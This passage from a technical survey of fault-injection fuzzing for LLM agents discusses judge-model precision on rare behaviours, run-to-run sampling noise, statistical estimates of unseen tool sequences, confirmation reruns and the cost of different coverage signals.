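The fuzzer also needs a rule for choosing between two faults in the same cell. It could keep the fault with fewer changes, which is easier to understand and mutate, or the one that produces the behaviour more reliably, though measuring reliability takes extra runs. It can't just keep the more harmful fault, because it has already stored the failures separately.

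### When the behaviour is rare

A judge model's labels are least trustworthy for unusual behaviour, which is what fuzzers look for. Suppose an agent shows a behaviour in 5 of 1,000 runs, and the judge catches 80% of those runs but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It correctly flags 5 × 0.8 = 4 runs and wrongly flags 995 × 0.02 ≈ 20, so only about 4 of its 24 flags are right.

In general, if p is the share of runs with the behaviour, s the share of real cases that the judge catches and f the share of other runs that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

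precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

With the same judge, the result depends heavily on how common the behaviour is.

| Runs with the behaviour, out of 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| 50 | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 200 | 160 | 16 | 91% |

Overall accuracy is misleading here. In the first row, the judge labels about 98% of runs correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would be correct on about 99.5%. κ is more informative, and it is only 0.27.

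Jia and colleagues' test set contained 281 errors marked by people, of which only 14 concerned the quality of the plan. The judge for that category had an accuracy of 92.5% but a precision of 37%, or about 10 correct flags and 17 false ones. Jia and colleagues point out that some of their judges' apparent mistakes were real errors that the annotators had missed, so the true precision is probably higher, but we can't tell from their figures by how much.

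The false-flag rate may also be higher than 2%. The judge that He and colleagues tested wrongly flagged most of the unaffected runs it was given, although those runs all contained a fault and were probably harder than average.

False flags do more damage in a fuzzer than in a report, because the fuzzer marks a behaviour as seen after the first flag. In the example, that flag is false about five times out of six. When it is false, the fuzzer keeps a fault that did not cause the behaviour and later discards one that does, because the label is no longer new.

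### Reducing the errors

The easiest improvement is to require the judge to quote evidence. Tan and colleagues told their judge to rely on concrete items, such as a tool call or a file, and not to accept the agent's claim that it had followed an instruction. A fuzzer can also use ordinary code to check that the quoted step exists and came after the fault, which would remove invented evidence and steps from before the fault.

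*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives some support for this. It reports that models were unreliable at labelling whole debates between agents without a structured record of evidence, especially for the finer categories. The models had particular trouble deciding whether a later answer had repaired an earlier mistake. Quotation does not solve that problem, because a judge can quote a real step and misread it. For example, a judge could correctly quote the call to find_order in run B and still be wrong about whether the agent was checking the refund.

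Another remedy is to query the judge several times and take the majority answer. If its mistakes were independent, three votes would raise the share of real cases caught from 80% to 90% and cut the false flags in the example from 20 to about one, so almost 80% of flags would be right. But a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. If it flags half of the 20 wrongly flagged runs every time, about ten false flags remain after the vote and precision reaches only about 30%.

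Jia and colleagues measured this consistency by running each judge five times on the same trajectories. Krippendorff's α, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.63 for plan quality to 0.93 for efficiency. Rewriting the plan-quality prompt with a more detailed scoring guide raised its α to 0.81. When α is high, repeated votes add little, but the judge can still be wrong because it may make the same mistake in every run.

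Using different models as judges makes shared mistakes less likely but produces more disputes. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several judge models the same inputs and definitions and found that they could disagree about why a run had failed. Someone has to settle those disagreements, and every extra vote adds to the cost of a run.

Checking the flags by hand takes little work when the behaviour is rare. In the example, a person would read 24 trajectories instead of 1,000 and could discard nearly all the false flags. The one real case that the judge missed would still be among the 976 unflagged trajectories, and a random check of 100 of them would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

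To measure a judge's error rates, testers have to choose the sample deliberately, because a random one might contain no examples of a rare label. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) selected runs so that both values of every label appeared. Precision in such a sample is far higher than in real runs, where the behaviour is rarer. If half the sample had the behaviour, 98% of the flags from the judge in the example would be right. Testers should use the sample's two error rates to recalculate precision for the frequency they expect in real runs.

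Human labels can also be unreliable. In *The Collaboration Tax*, four experts looking for made-up values in long transcripts reached a κ of only 0.398. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators traced failures to their source. Their initial α was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, and they discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. Tan and colleagues' annotators did much better on a narrower task, in which each label had a written condition and a required behaviour. "Looked up the refund after the timeout and before any second request" is therefore a safer label than "recovered sensibly", and ordinary code could also check it.

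## How much apparent novelty is sampling noise

An agent may behave differently on two runs of the same task, so a fuzzer can mistake this variation for novelty even when the labels are perfect. It then keeps a fault that did nothing and goes on to mutate it, which wastes more runs.

How serious the sampling noise is depends on what the fuzzer compares. Agents tend to call the same tools in roughly the same order each time, which is encouraging for coverage signals. But they often fail to repeat a whole sequence exactly, and a fuzzer like VeriGrey checks for exact matches.

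### Ten runs of the same task

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or adding up the value of a stockroom, for 1,140 runs in total. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word, was 1, the default for most providers.

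Yagubyan's first measure, tool sequence similarity, compares the tool names in two runs, a and b:

similarity(a, b) = 1 − edit distance(a, b) / length of the longer sequence

The edit distance is the smallest number of tools that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. Run B is a normal refund with one extra lookup, for a total of five calls, so the similarity between the two is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The score for a task is the average over all 45 pairs of its ten runs.

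The second measure, argument consistency, compares the arguments at each step. If F<sub>a</sub> and F<sub>b</sub> are the sets of argument names and values in the two calls, then

consistency = |F<sub>a</sub> ∩ F<sub>b</sub>| / |F<sub>a</sub> ∪ F<sub>b</sub>|

Suppose two refunds have the same order number and amount, but one gives the reason as "late delivery" and the other as "arrived late". They share two of four distinct pairs, so they score 0.5. The measure matches calls by position, so one extra lookup can lower the score of every later step.

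Tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. The final replies to the user were identical in fewer than 5% of pairs.

| Model | Tool sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Identical final replies | Distinct sequences in ten runs | Chance that a later run adds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 7.0% | 1.6 | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.9% | 1.6 | 7% |
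| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 4.1% | 1.8 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 4.7% | 2.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 7.5% | 1.6 | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 1.4% | 3.3 | 26% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. GPT-4.1 produces an average of 1.6 distinct sequences in ten runs. The first run accounts for one of these, so the other nine add 0.6 in total, which is about a 7% chance of a new sequence per run. A fuzzer that recorded one normal run and then tried nine faults that had no effect would therefore keep 0.6 of those faults on average with GPT-4.1, and 2.3 with Llama 3.3.

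Many normal runs can appear novel even when average similarity is high. Suppose the refund agent makes an unnecessary second lookup in five of ten normal runs. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 25 differ and score 0.8 each, so the average is 0.89, slightly above Yagubyan's. But if the fuzzer's one recorded run lacks the extra lookup, half of later normal runs will not match it.

Raw arguments are an even worse coverage signal because argument consistency is 0.69. A fuzzer that compared final replies would count almost every run as new.

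### Consistency and success

Variation in tool order was associated with failure. In model-task combinations with a tool-order similarity of 0.90 or more, agents got 90.2% of runs right, compared with 61.2% in the less consistent combinations. Argument consistency had no significant link with success. Many differences in arguments were trivial, such as "Alice" versus "alice".

The first result follows partly from how runs were scored. Yagubyan counted a run as correct only if it called every required tool, so a missing call lowers both the similarity and the success rate.

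*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring only the final answer. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, using three tools to search documents, read them and submit an answer. The average number of distinct tool-call sequences per question ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. The models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions with at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time on questions with four or more. Harder questions explain part of that gap, but a link remained for three of the four models after Mehta controlled for difficulty.

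False novelty will be most common on the tasks that are hardest for the agent, which are probably the tasks a tester most wants to examine. A tester who gives every task the same number of normal runs will underestimate the noise on these hard tasks.

Yagubyan found no link between arguments and success. This is a reason to ignore most arguments, but not refund amounts, because Yagubyan's tasks did not include them.

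### Differences that begin before the fault

In Yagubyan's runs, 60% of first differences came in the first two steps, but those two steps were most of the run, since even the hard tasks averaged only 3.0 tool calls.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 much longer trajectories from coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. Pairs of runs diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. This measure counts any difference in wording. Most of these differences are probably harmless, but a small one can lead to larger ones. In one pair, the models' reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one model wrote that it would search for a particular class and searched a single file, while the other wrote that it would check the source code and searched a whole directory. The first run failed and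 the second succeeded.

A fuzzer can rule out some false novelty by checking when a run first differs from a normal one. If the fault hits the third call, issue_refund, but the run already differed at the second call, the fault did not cause that difference. The fuzzer could also replay a recorded normal run up to the fault, so that the model makes fresh choices only after the fault fires.

Replay does not control random choices made after the fault. These choices made the first action differ in 18% of Li's pairs. An agent that chose between two actions and picked the less common one 10% of the time would produce the same rate (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18).

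### Longer tasks and newer models

More steps give an agent more chances to vary. In Mehta's question-answering study, questions that took more steps also produced more distinct sequences, with rank correlations between 0.50 and 0.74 depending on the model. The refund agent makes only four calls, so its runs should vary less than those of agents that take more steps.

Novelty is hard to tell from sampling noise in coding agents. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Average run length ranged from about 10 steps for GPT-5 to 79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The commands in two runs of the same task had an average similarity of only 0.07 to 0.32, so a fuzzer that compared exact command sequences would probably treat nearly every run as new. Run length doesn't fully explain the low similarity, because GPT-5 had both the shortest runs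 and the lowest similarity. These agents typed free-form shell commands, which leave far more room for variation than a fixed list of tools.

Newer models do not seem to solve the problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task on τ-bench and GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks. Consistency improved little over two years of releases, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs vary more.

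They used two measures of consistency between trajectories. One is based on edit distance, like Yagubyan's. The other compares only how often each type of action occurs, regardless of sequence. Agents scored much higher on the second. For example, if the refund agent reads the policy before it finds the order, the frequencies are unchanged, but the edit-based similarity to a normal run falls to 0.5.

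As a compromise, the fuzzer could use the number of times each tool appears in the run as its signal. These counts are unaffected by harmless changes of order, but they still distinguish run A, with two refund calls, and run B, with two lookups, from a normal run. However, they don't show whether the agent sent an email before or after the refund.

### Turning the temperature down

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word, reduces sampling noise fairly well on short tasks. Mehta tried this on 20 questions with five runs each. Claude and Gemini produced the same sequence in all five runs of each question, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 distinct sequences per question and Llama averaged 2.3.

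Setting the temperature to zero works less well on long tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it only delayed the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of that difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th, which is still near the start of the run. Providers process many requests together on parallel hardware, and tiny rounding differences can change which token the model ranks highest.

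Temperature zero also changes the agent under test. In one of the two scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2, another coding model, did about equally well at both settings. Even if the success rate doesn't drop, fuzzing at temperature zero may never trigger a behaviour that customers would encounter in one run out of twenty. Many reasoning models don't let users set the temperature.

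Testers should also check that the temperature setting works as expected. Mehta's Gemini runs were at first almost identical at a temperature of 0.7, because the service did not fully apply the temperature until a second sampling setting was changed. A tester who used those runs as the baseline would have badly underestimated the noise.

### States, plans and labels

Li's repeated runs nearly always gave the same result for whether the agent had duplicated an action. The files that Mehta's coding agents produced varied much more. Pairs of patches for the same bug had an average similarity of 0.13 to 0.42, depending on the model, so a hash of the changed files would be new on almost every run.

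Some of that variety is superficial. When an agent submitted a wrong patch on all five runs of a task, its patches scored 0.18 to 0.39 for text overlap but 0.80 to 0.91 for similarity of meaning, measured with language-model embeddings. The second measure runs high, since even patches for unrelated bugs scored about 0.5, but the gap suggests the agents often made the same mistake in different words. An abstraction such as "edited the right function" would vary less between runs than the text of the edit.

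Pass or fail is coarser still, and even that can vary between runs. Given five attempts per task, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in one scaffold but only 15.5% every time, so it both passed and failed on about 37% of tasks. The failure check therefore needs a baseline too, because if the agent sometimes fails a task without any fault, a failure with a fault is weak evidence that the fault caused it.

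Plans vary in their wording even when the agent's actions don't. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, ran two small open-weight models 100 times on each of two four-step tasks. The tools, workflow stages and output were nearly always the same, but the written plans varied, with differences as slight as "load_document" and "Load Document". As a result, only 42% of the runs by one of the models, Gemma, exactly matched its most common run on one task, and 56% did on the other.

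Dhage then required each plan to be a list of permitted stages and tools, and rejected any plan that did not fit. The share of identical runs rose to between 98% and 100% in all four combinations of model and task. A fuzzer could use the same fixed vocabulary for plan steps, but it should not copy the whole design, because Dhage's scaffold also allowed only one tool at each stage. That limit would prevent the refund agent from making the extra lookup in run B.

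Labels have two sources of noise, because the agent may behave differently and the judge may label the same behaviour differently. Jia and colleagues' repeated gradings measure only the second, since their judges reread the same trajectories. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, come closer to measuring the first. They compare the meaning of the actions in two runs that start from the same point. The distance d between two actions is 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The score for a starting point s is the expected total over later steps:

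U(s, s) = E[Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> d(a<sub>t</sub>, a′<sub>t</sub>)]

Here a<sub>t</sub> and a′<sub>t</sub> are the actions of the two runs at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. A small neural network learns to predict the score, so a fuzzer could in principle use it to estimate how unpredictable the agent is when a fault fires, and require more evidence of novelty where the score is high.

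The measure pairs actions by step number, so one extra lookup misaligns every later pair. Abichandani and colleagues developed it mainly as a training signal to make agents more consistent and did not test it on injected faults.

If a second model plays the customer, it may word the request differently each time, which adds another source of variation. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes statistical measures of how consistent outputs and trajectories remain under meaning-preserving changes such as rewording.

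### Estimating the noise from baseline runs

Published averages are only a rough guide to any particular agent. A tester can measure the noise directly with baseline runs, which repeat the same task with no fault, and use them to estimate how likely the next fault-free run is to show something that none of the earlier ones did.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen only once or twice to estimate how many remain unseen. In ordinary fuzzing, each input corresponds to an animal, and the path it takes through the program corresponds to the animal's species. For baseline runs of an agent, each run corresponds to an animal and its tool sequence to the species.

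The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers, is

P(next run is new) ≈ f<sub>1</sub> / n

where n is the number of runs and f<sub>1</sub> is the number of sequences that occurred exactly once. The reasoning is simple. Any of the n runs could equally well have come last. The last run would have been new only if no other run had the same sequence, and that is true of f<sub>1</sub> of them.

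Suppose a tester makes 100 baseline runs of the refund task and sees 19 distinct sequences:

| Sequences | Times each occurred | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 common ones | Three or more | 80 |
| 4 | Twice | 8 |
| 12 | Once | 12 |

The next fault-free run then has about a 12/100 = 12% chance of being new. If the fuzzer tries 200 faults that have no effect on the agent and compares each run with these 100, it will keep about 24 of them by mistake. With only 100 runs, the estimate is rough. By a standard approximation, the true chance is between about 4% and 20%, or 7 to 41 false keeps.

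The Chao1 estimate, which Bhardwaj uses for path coverage, gives the total number of sequences, including those not yet seen:

S<sub>total</sub> ≈ S<sub>seen</sub> + ((n − 1)/n) × f<sub>1</sub>² / (2f<sub>2</sub>)

where f<sub>2</sub> is the number of sequences that occurred exactly twice. Here it gives 19 + 0.99 × 144/8 ≈ 37, so about 18 sequences are still unseen. Strictly, Chao1 estimates a lower bound, and there could be many more very rare ones.

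The figure of 24 assumes a fixed baseline. If the fuzzer instead adds each new sequence to its records, the same stray sequence can fool it only once. Böhme gives a formula for the number of new species that m further samples will find. With f<sub>0</sub> for the number still unseen, it is

f<sub>0</sub> × [1 − (1 − f<sub>1</sub>/(nf<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>1</sub>))<sup>m</sup>]

For f<sub>0</sub> = 18 and m = 200, this gives about 13 false keeps instead of 24. The forecast is loose because it projects to three times the original sample, and ecologists normally advise against going beyond twice.

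Both estimates assume that the chance of each sequence stays the same. An ordinary greybox fuzzer breaks this assumption because it changes what it tests in response to earlier results, although Böhme found that the estimates still worked well for AFL. Baseline runs fit the assumption better if the tester resets the environment each time and the model doesn't change. Providers sometimes update hosted models, so it is worth repeating a few baseline runs during a long campaign.

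The same counts work for any signal that puts each run in a category, including database hashes and judge labels. With judge labels, the estimate covers noise from both the judge and the runs, because a label that occurs once counts the same whether the judge made a mistake or the run was odd.

### What a baseline misses

A baseline without faults cannot measure the noise that a fault adds. When a refund goes through, the agent has little left to decide, but after a timeout it could reasonably check, retry or escalate. Yagubyan's deliberately vague tasks had a similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.89 for the others, and a timeout probably lowers similarity too.

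Suppose the agent checks the order after 70% of timeouts and escalates after the rest. The fuzzer runs the fault once and records a check. It then lengthens the timeout by one second, and the agent happens to escalate. The sequence is new, but the extra second didn't cause it. To avoid attributing such random variation to the mutation, the fuzzer should compare a mutated fault with several runs of the original fault, as well as with the fault-free baseline.

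A large baseline has the opposite problem of making real effects look familiar. In one normal run out of 100, the refund agent might happen to look up the order again after a successful refund, producing the same tool sequence as run B. A fuzzer that checks only whether a sequence has occurred before would then discard the timeout fault, even if the fault makes the agent repeat the lookup every time.

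The fuzzer should store how often each sequence occurred and keep faults that make a rare sequence common. If a sequence has a 1% chance of appearing in a normal run, the chance of seeing it in three out of three runs is one in a million. A rate estimated from a single baseline sighting is unreliable, but even if the true rate were 5%, the chance would be only one in 8,000.

### Rerunning a fault before keeping it

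A confirmation rule removes most of the remaining false novelty. When a fault produces a new sequence, the fuzzer runs the fault twice more and keeps it only if the sequence appears in at least one rerun. If the sequence appears with probability p in each run, the rule keeps the fault with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The table compares this rule with a stricter one and with one that uses more compute.

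| Chance of the behaviour per run | Recurs in at least one of two reruns | Recurs in both reruns | Recurs in at least one of five reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 36% | 99% |
| 20% | 36% | 4% | 67% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.25% | 23% |
| 2% | 4% | 0.04% | 10% |

If the stray sequences in the refund example each have a 2% chance of appearing per run, the rule cuts the 24 false keeps to about one. The rule must require the same sequence to reappear, though. If any new sequence counted as confirmation, a rerun would have a 12% chance of confirming a false keep, and about five of the 24 would remain.

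The rule works well for behaviours that a fault causes most of the time, but it loses most of the rare ones. If a fault leads the agent in 5% of runs to retry a payment without checking, the rule discards the fault nine times out of ten, even after the retry has appeared once. To keep such a fault 80% of the time, the fuzzer would need 32 reruns.

Reruns alone can't separate real behaviours from sampling noise, because a real behaviour that appears in 5% of runs looks much like a stray one that appears in 2%. Instead of discarding unconfirmed faults, the fuzzer could put them on a second list and mutate them less often. Failures don't need confirmation, since the fuzzer files them anyway, but reruns help estimate how often they happen.

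### Unstable branches in AFL

AFL has a similar problem when timers or leftover state change a program's path. It runs each input it adds to the corpus several times and flags the steps between blocks that vary between runs. It then reports a stability score, the percentage of steps that stayed the same. AFL++ also marks the flagged steps as already seen, so they can no longer cause an input to be added to the corpus.

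Ignoring the parts of a program that vary, as AFL++ does, is sensible when the instability is incidental. A tester fuzzing an image library isn't studying its timers, and most of the program is stable. With an agent, the steps that vary are the model's decisions, which the tester wants to study. If one baseline run in 100 contains a second lookup after the refund, AFL++'s rule would make the fuzzer permanently ignore that transition, including the careful check in run B.

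The rule does suit arguments. The fuzzer could make 20 baseline runs and ignore any argument whose value changes between them. For the refund agent, that would keep the order number and the amount without anyone choosing them by hand. Someone should still read the list of ignored arguments, because if the agent got the amount wrong in even one of the 20 runs, the fuzzer would ignore amounts from then on.

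## What each signal costs when every run is expensive

Baseline runs and reruns cut down false novelty, but each one costs about as much as testing another fault. A coverage signal adds to the bill in four ways:

- **Instrumentation.** Someone has to make the agent and its environment record what the signal needs, mostly once.
- **Computation.** The fuzzer works out the signal after every run.
- **Confirmation.** The fuzzer reruns faults that seem to have caused something new.
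- **Corpus growth.** If the signal is too fine, the corpus fills with faults that are not worth mutating, and the fuzzer spends later runs on them.

The fourth cost doesn't appear on any invoice, because it consists of ordinary runs spent on the wrong faults. A tester can estimate the rest as

total = I + N(c + s) + rfN(c + s)

where I is the cost of instrumentation, N the number of runs, c the price of a run, s the price of computing the signal once, f the share of runs that look new and r the number of reruns for each of those.

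Suppose a campaign has 1,000 runs at $1 each, 12% of them look new, and the fuzzer reruns each of those faults twice. The 240 reruns cost $240. Having a judge model read every trajectory at $0.02 each costs $20 for the original runs and about $5 for the reruns. The judge can't replace the reruns, because a new label may also be noise, but it can pay for itself if its labels vary less than the raw tool calls. If using the labels halved the share of runs that look new, the campaign would save $120 in reruns and spend about $22 on the judge.

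### When judging costs more than rerunning

A single judge call has been measured to cost up to about two cents. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trimmed each trajectory to at most 50,000 characters and sent it to a judge once. Over 73 failed runs, the average cost per trajectory was $0.0015 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $0.018 with Gemini 3 Flash. AgentRx, which makes several calls per trajectory, cost $0.034 and took more than three and a half minutes on average. *AgentHER* (2026), which turns failed runs into training data, spent $1.78 on model calls for 3,000 trajectories with one judge and $2.98 with two.

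Judging every run costs more than the reruns when s is greater than rfc, which is $0.24 in the example. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens, so $0.24 buys 48,000 tokens of trajectory, ignoring the judge's output. At MiniMax M2.7's price of $0.30 per million, it buys 800,000. A long coding run could easily exceed 48,000 tokens, but a run that long probably costs more than $1, so its reruns would cost more too. If each run cost $10, the limit at $5 per million would rise to 480,000 tokens.

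The cost of judging relative to the cost of a run matters more than the run's length alone. Judging can cost more than the run when a strong model judges a cheap agent, or when few runs look new. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), adding a judge to an agent's training raised training time from 8.8 hours on four GPUs to 11.7 hours on five, or 66% more GPU time.

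Asking the judge many separate questions also multiplies the cost. Tan and colleagues' tasks had about 61 written constraints each, so making one call per constraint, at $0.02 each, would cost about $1.22 per run, more than the run itself. *Signals and Queries* (2026) measured about 69,000 prompt tokens per user message when a system used a separate call to check whether each of 36 policies applied to a conversation. A fuzzer can avoid most of this extra cost by putting all the questions in one request, as *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) does when it labels tens of subgoals across hundreds of steps.

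### The five signals compared

| Signal | Setting it up | Computing it for one run | Reruns and corpus growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool sequences | A logging line wherever the scaffold calls a tool | Almost free | Many reruns and no practical limit on the corpus with full sequences; few with adjacent pairs |
| Environment states | A resettable environment and a state abstraction | A database comparison, with no model calls | Few with a good abstraction; nearly every run looks new with raw rows |
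| Error-handling branches | A coverage tool or a line in each handler | Almost free | Few, since the number of handlers and tools is limited |
| Plan changes | Little if the agent keeps a to-do list; otherwise rules for each task | Free with rules, about the price of a judge call without them | Depends on how well the fuzzer matches reworded steps |
| Judge labels | A prompt, a list of labels and a sample labelled by people | Roughly $0.001 to $0.03 | Few with a fixed list; the judge must also read every rerun |

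Zhang and colleagues describe their logging wrapper as lightweight, and any plausible amount of logging would cost far less than a model call. The main cost of using tool sequences is the reruns needed to confirm apparent novelty. At the false-novelty rates in Yagubyan's data, reruns for 1,000 runs with faults that had no effect would cost between $140 and $520, depending on the model.

Most of the effort in using environment states goes into setting up the environment. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* starts each original test and its mutant from separate copies of the agent's memory. If the memory system can't make copies, the fuzzer has to replay the whole history of interactions to rebuild the state. Mutations of the stored memory also found failures more slowly at first than mutations of the question, because each one needed a new state. A refund database is easier to copy, but someone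 still has to build a test version of the payment service.

Judging is slower than reading a log but not slow compared with an agent run. *MCAIR* (2026) reports 1 to 3 seconds per judge call. Giving the judge the full trajectory instead of only the final answer raised the average from 1,160 tokens to about 5,000. The full trajectory is worth the extra tokens, because a refund agent that has paid twice will often give the same final answer as one that paid once. *MCAIR* itself uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations in under a fifth of a millisecond, but testers who reach a model only through a provider's service usually can't see those activations.

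Storing complete trajectories makes choosing a signal cheaper because, as Bhardwaj points out, a tester can compute coverage from stored runs without running the agent again. The tester could compare several levels of detail on the same 100 baseline runs and reject any that make most of those runs look new. The stored runs can't show which faults the fuzzer would have mutated next under a different signal.

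### How fine the signal should be

An agent with ten tools can produce 10² = 100 adjacent pairs of calls, but 10⁸ = 100 million different sequences of eight calls. Once the plausible pairs have all occurred, a fuzzer that compares pairs finds nothing new in later runs, so the signal no longer helps it choose which faults to keep. A fuzzer that compares full sequences could find that all of its 1,000 runs are new and keep every fault, so that signal wouldn't help it choose either.

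Wang, Duan and colleagues studied this trade-off in ordinary fuzzing in *Be Sensitive and Collaborative* (2019). They call one coverage measure more sensitive than another if the first separates every pair of inputs that the second does, and some that the second does not. Full tool sequences are therefore more sensitive than adjacent tool pairs. Tool sequences and final database states can't be ranked against each other, because only sequences distinguish run B from a normal run and only states distinguish run C from one.

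Wang and colleagues added several measures to a version of AFL. One recorded the last eight steps between blocks instead of only the latest. Another, the most sensitive in practice, also recorded every memory address the program read or wrote. The table gives results after 24 hours of fuzzing on four small programs with planted bugs. Each cell shows the number of inputs in the corpus, then the number of bugs found.

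| Program | Branch coverage | Last eight steps | Memory accesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| base64 | 208 inputs, 45 bugs | 425 inputs, 45 bugs | 16,372 inputs, 44 bugs |
| md5sum | 706 inputs, 54 bugs | 4,958 inputs, 51 bugs | 75,323 inputs, 35 bugs |
| uniq | 104 inputs, 29 bugs | 153 inputs, 29 bugs | 43,928 inputs, 29 bugs |
| who | 223 inputs, 261 bugs | 470 inputs, 299 bugs | 14,183 inputs, 301 bugs |

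Recording memory accesses made the corpus at least 60 times larger than branch coverage did, but found clearly more bugs in only one program. In a larger test on 205 programs, fuzzing with moderately sensitive measures crashed more programs than fuzzing with branch coverage, but fuzzing with the two measures that tracked memory crashed fewer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having too many inputs in the corpus, which leaves little or no time to mutate each one.

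Signals that were too coarse also did harm. Tests using a measure that also recorded the chain of function calls crashed 13 programs that tests using branch coverage did not. For nine of those programs, branch coverage would have discarded at least one of the inputs that led to the crash. Recording the last four steps worked best between 30 and 90 minutes, and after that the measure with function calls worked best.

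These fuzzers had enough runs to tolerate mistakes that an agent fuzzer can't. Wang and colleagues give their budgets in hours, but even at 100 runs a second, 24 hours would allow more than eight million runs, or over 100 for each of the 75,323 inputs for md5sum. Zhang and colleagues allowed 100 agent runs per campaign, and *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* used 2,000 to 8,000 executions. With 1,000 runs, an agent fuzzer can try about 50 mutations of each fault in a corpus of 20, but only five of each in a corpus of 200.

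Spending more on runs brings diminishing returns in coverage. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), a study of a million fuzzing sessions, cites earlier work in which coverage grew logarithmically over long campaigns. If agents behave similarly, going from 1,000 runs to 10,000 will add only about as much coverage as going from 100 to 1,000.

Combining signals of moderate detail may work better than making one signal very detailed. Wang and colleagues ran 14 copies of the fuzzer for six hours. When all 14 used branch coverage, they crashed 94 of the 205 programs. When the 14 were split evenly among seven measures, they crashed 109, or 110 if the copies shared inputs. Sharing was less reliable on other programs and sometimes did worse than branch coverage alone. An agent fuzzer has too few runs to support seven separate corpora, but it could combine adjacent pairs with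 a coarse database state and the names of the handlers that ran.

### What an unfiltered corpus costs

Rerunning faults to check whether they really cause something new can save money, because the fuzzer otherwise wastes runs on mutating those that don't. Suppose that of the 120 faults that seemed to cause something new, 20 really did, and the tester has another $1,000 to spend on mutating the faults the fuzzer keeps. If the fuzzer keeps all 120 and chooses among them evenly, only about $167 goes to the 20 real ones.

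If it first spends $240 on two reruns of each, it has $760 left. If real behaviours appear in 60% of runs and stray ones in 2%, the confirmation rule from the previous section keeps about 17 real faults and 4 false ones. About $615 of the remaining money then goes to real faults, nearly four times as much as without the reruns. But if real behaviours appear in only 5% of runs, the rule discards 18 of the 20 real faults.

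### Stopping the reruns early

A fixed number of reruns wastes money when the first few already settle the matter. Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* uses a sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence after every run and stops when it is strong enough. The paper applies it to an agent's pass rate. The test compares two possibilities, that the pass rate is still at least θ or that it has fallen to θ − δ or less. Each run adds to a running score:

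- a pass adds log((θ − δ)/θ), which is negative;
- a failure adds log((1 − θ + δ)/(1 − θ)), which is positive.

The test accepts the agent when the score falls to log(β/(1 − α)) and reports a decline when it rises to log((1 − β)/α). Here α is the accepted risk of a false alarm and β the accepted risk of missing a real decline.

With θ = 0.9, δ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, each pass adds −0.118, each failure adds 0.693, and the limits are −2.25 and 2.89. An agent that never fails is accepted after 20 runs. By the paper's formulas, an agent needs about 54 runs on average whether it passes exactly 90% or exactly 80% of the time, although the paper's worked example gives 52 and 34 runs, respectively.

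A fuzzer could use the same sequential test on a new behaviour, scoring each rerun by whether the behaviour reappears. If the behaviour occurs in 60% of runs and noise in 2%, the fuzzer can tell them apart by keeping the fault if the first rerun shows the behaviour, or discarding it after three misses in a row. Separating a 5% behaviour from 2% noise takes about 150 reruns on average. Sequential testing therefore saves money when a behaviour is much more common than the noise, but rare behaviours are still expensive to confirm.

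### The fingerprint experiment

*AgentAssay* also replaces the pass-or-fail result with a behavioural fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers computed from each trajectory. They include how often the agent used each tool, the length of the run, the length of the final output, errors and recoveries, and cost. Hotelling's T² test then compares the average fingerprints of two groups of runs:

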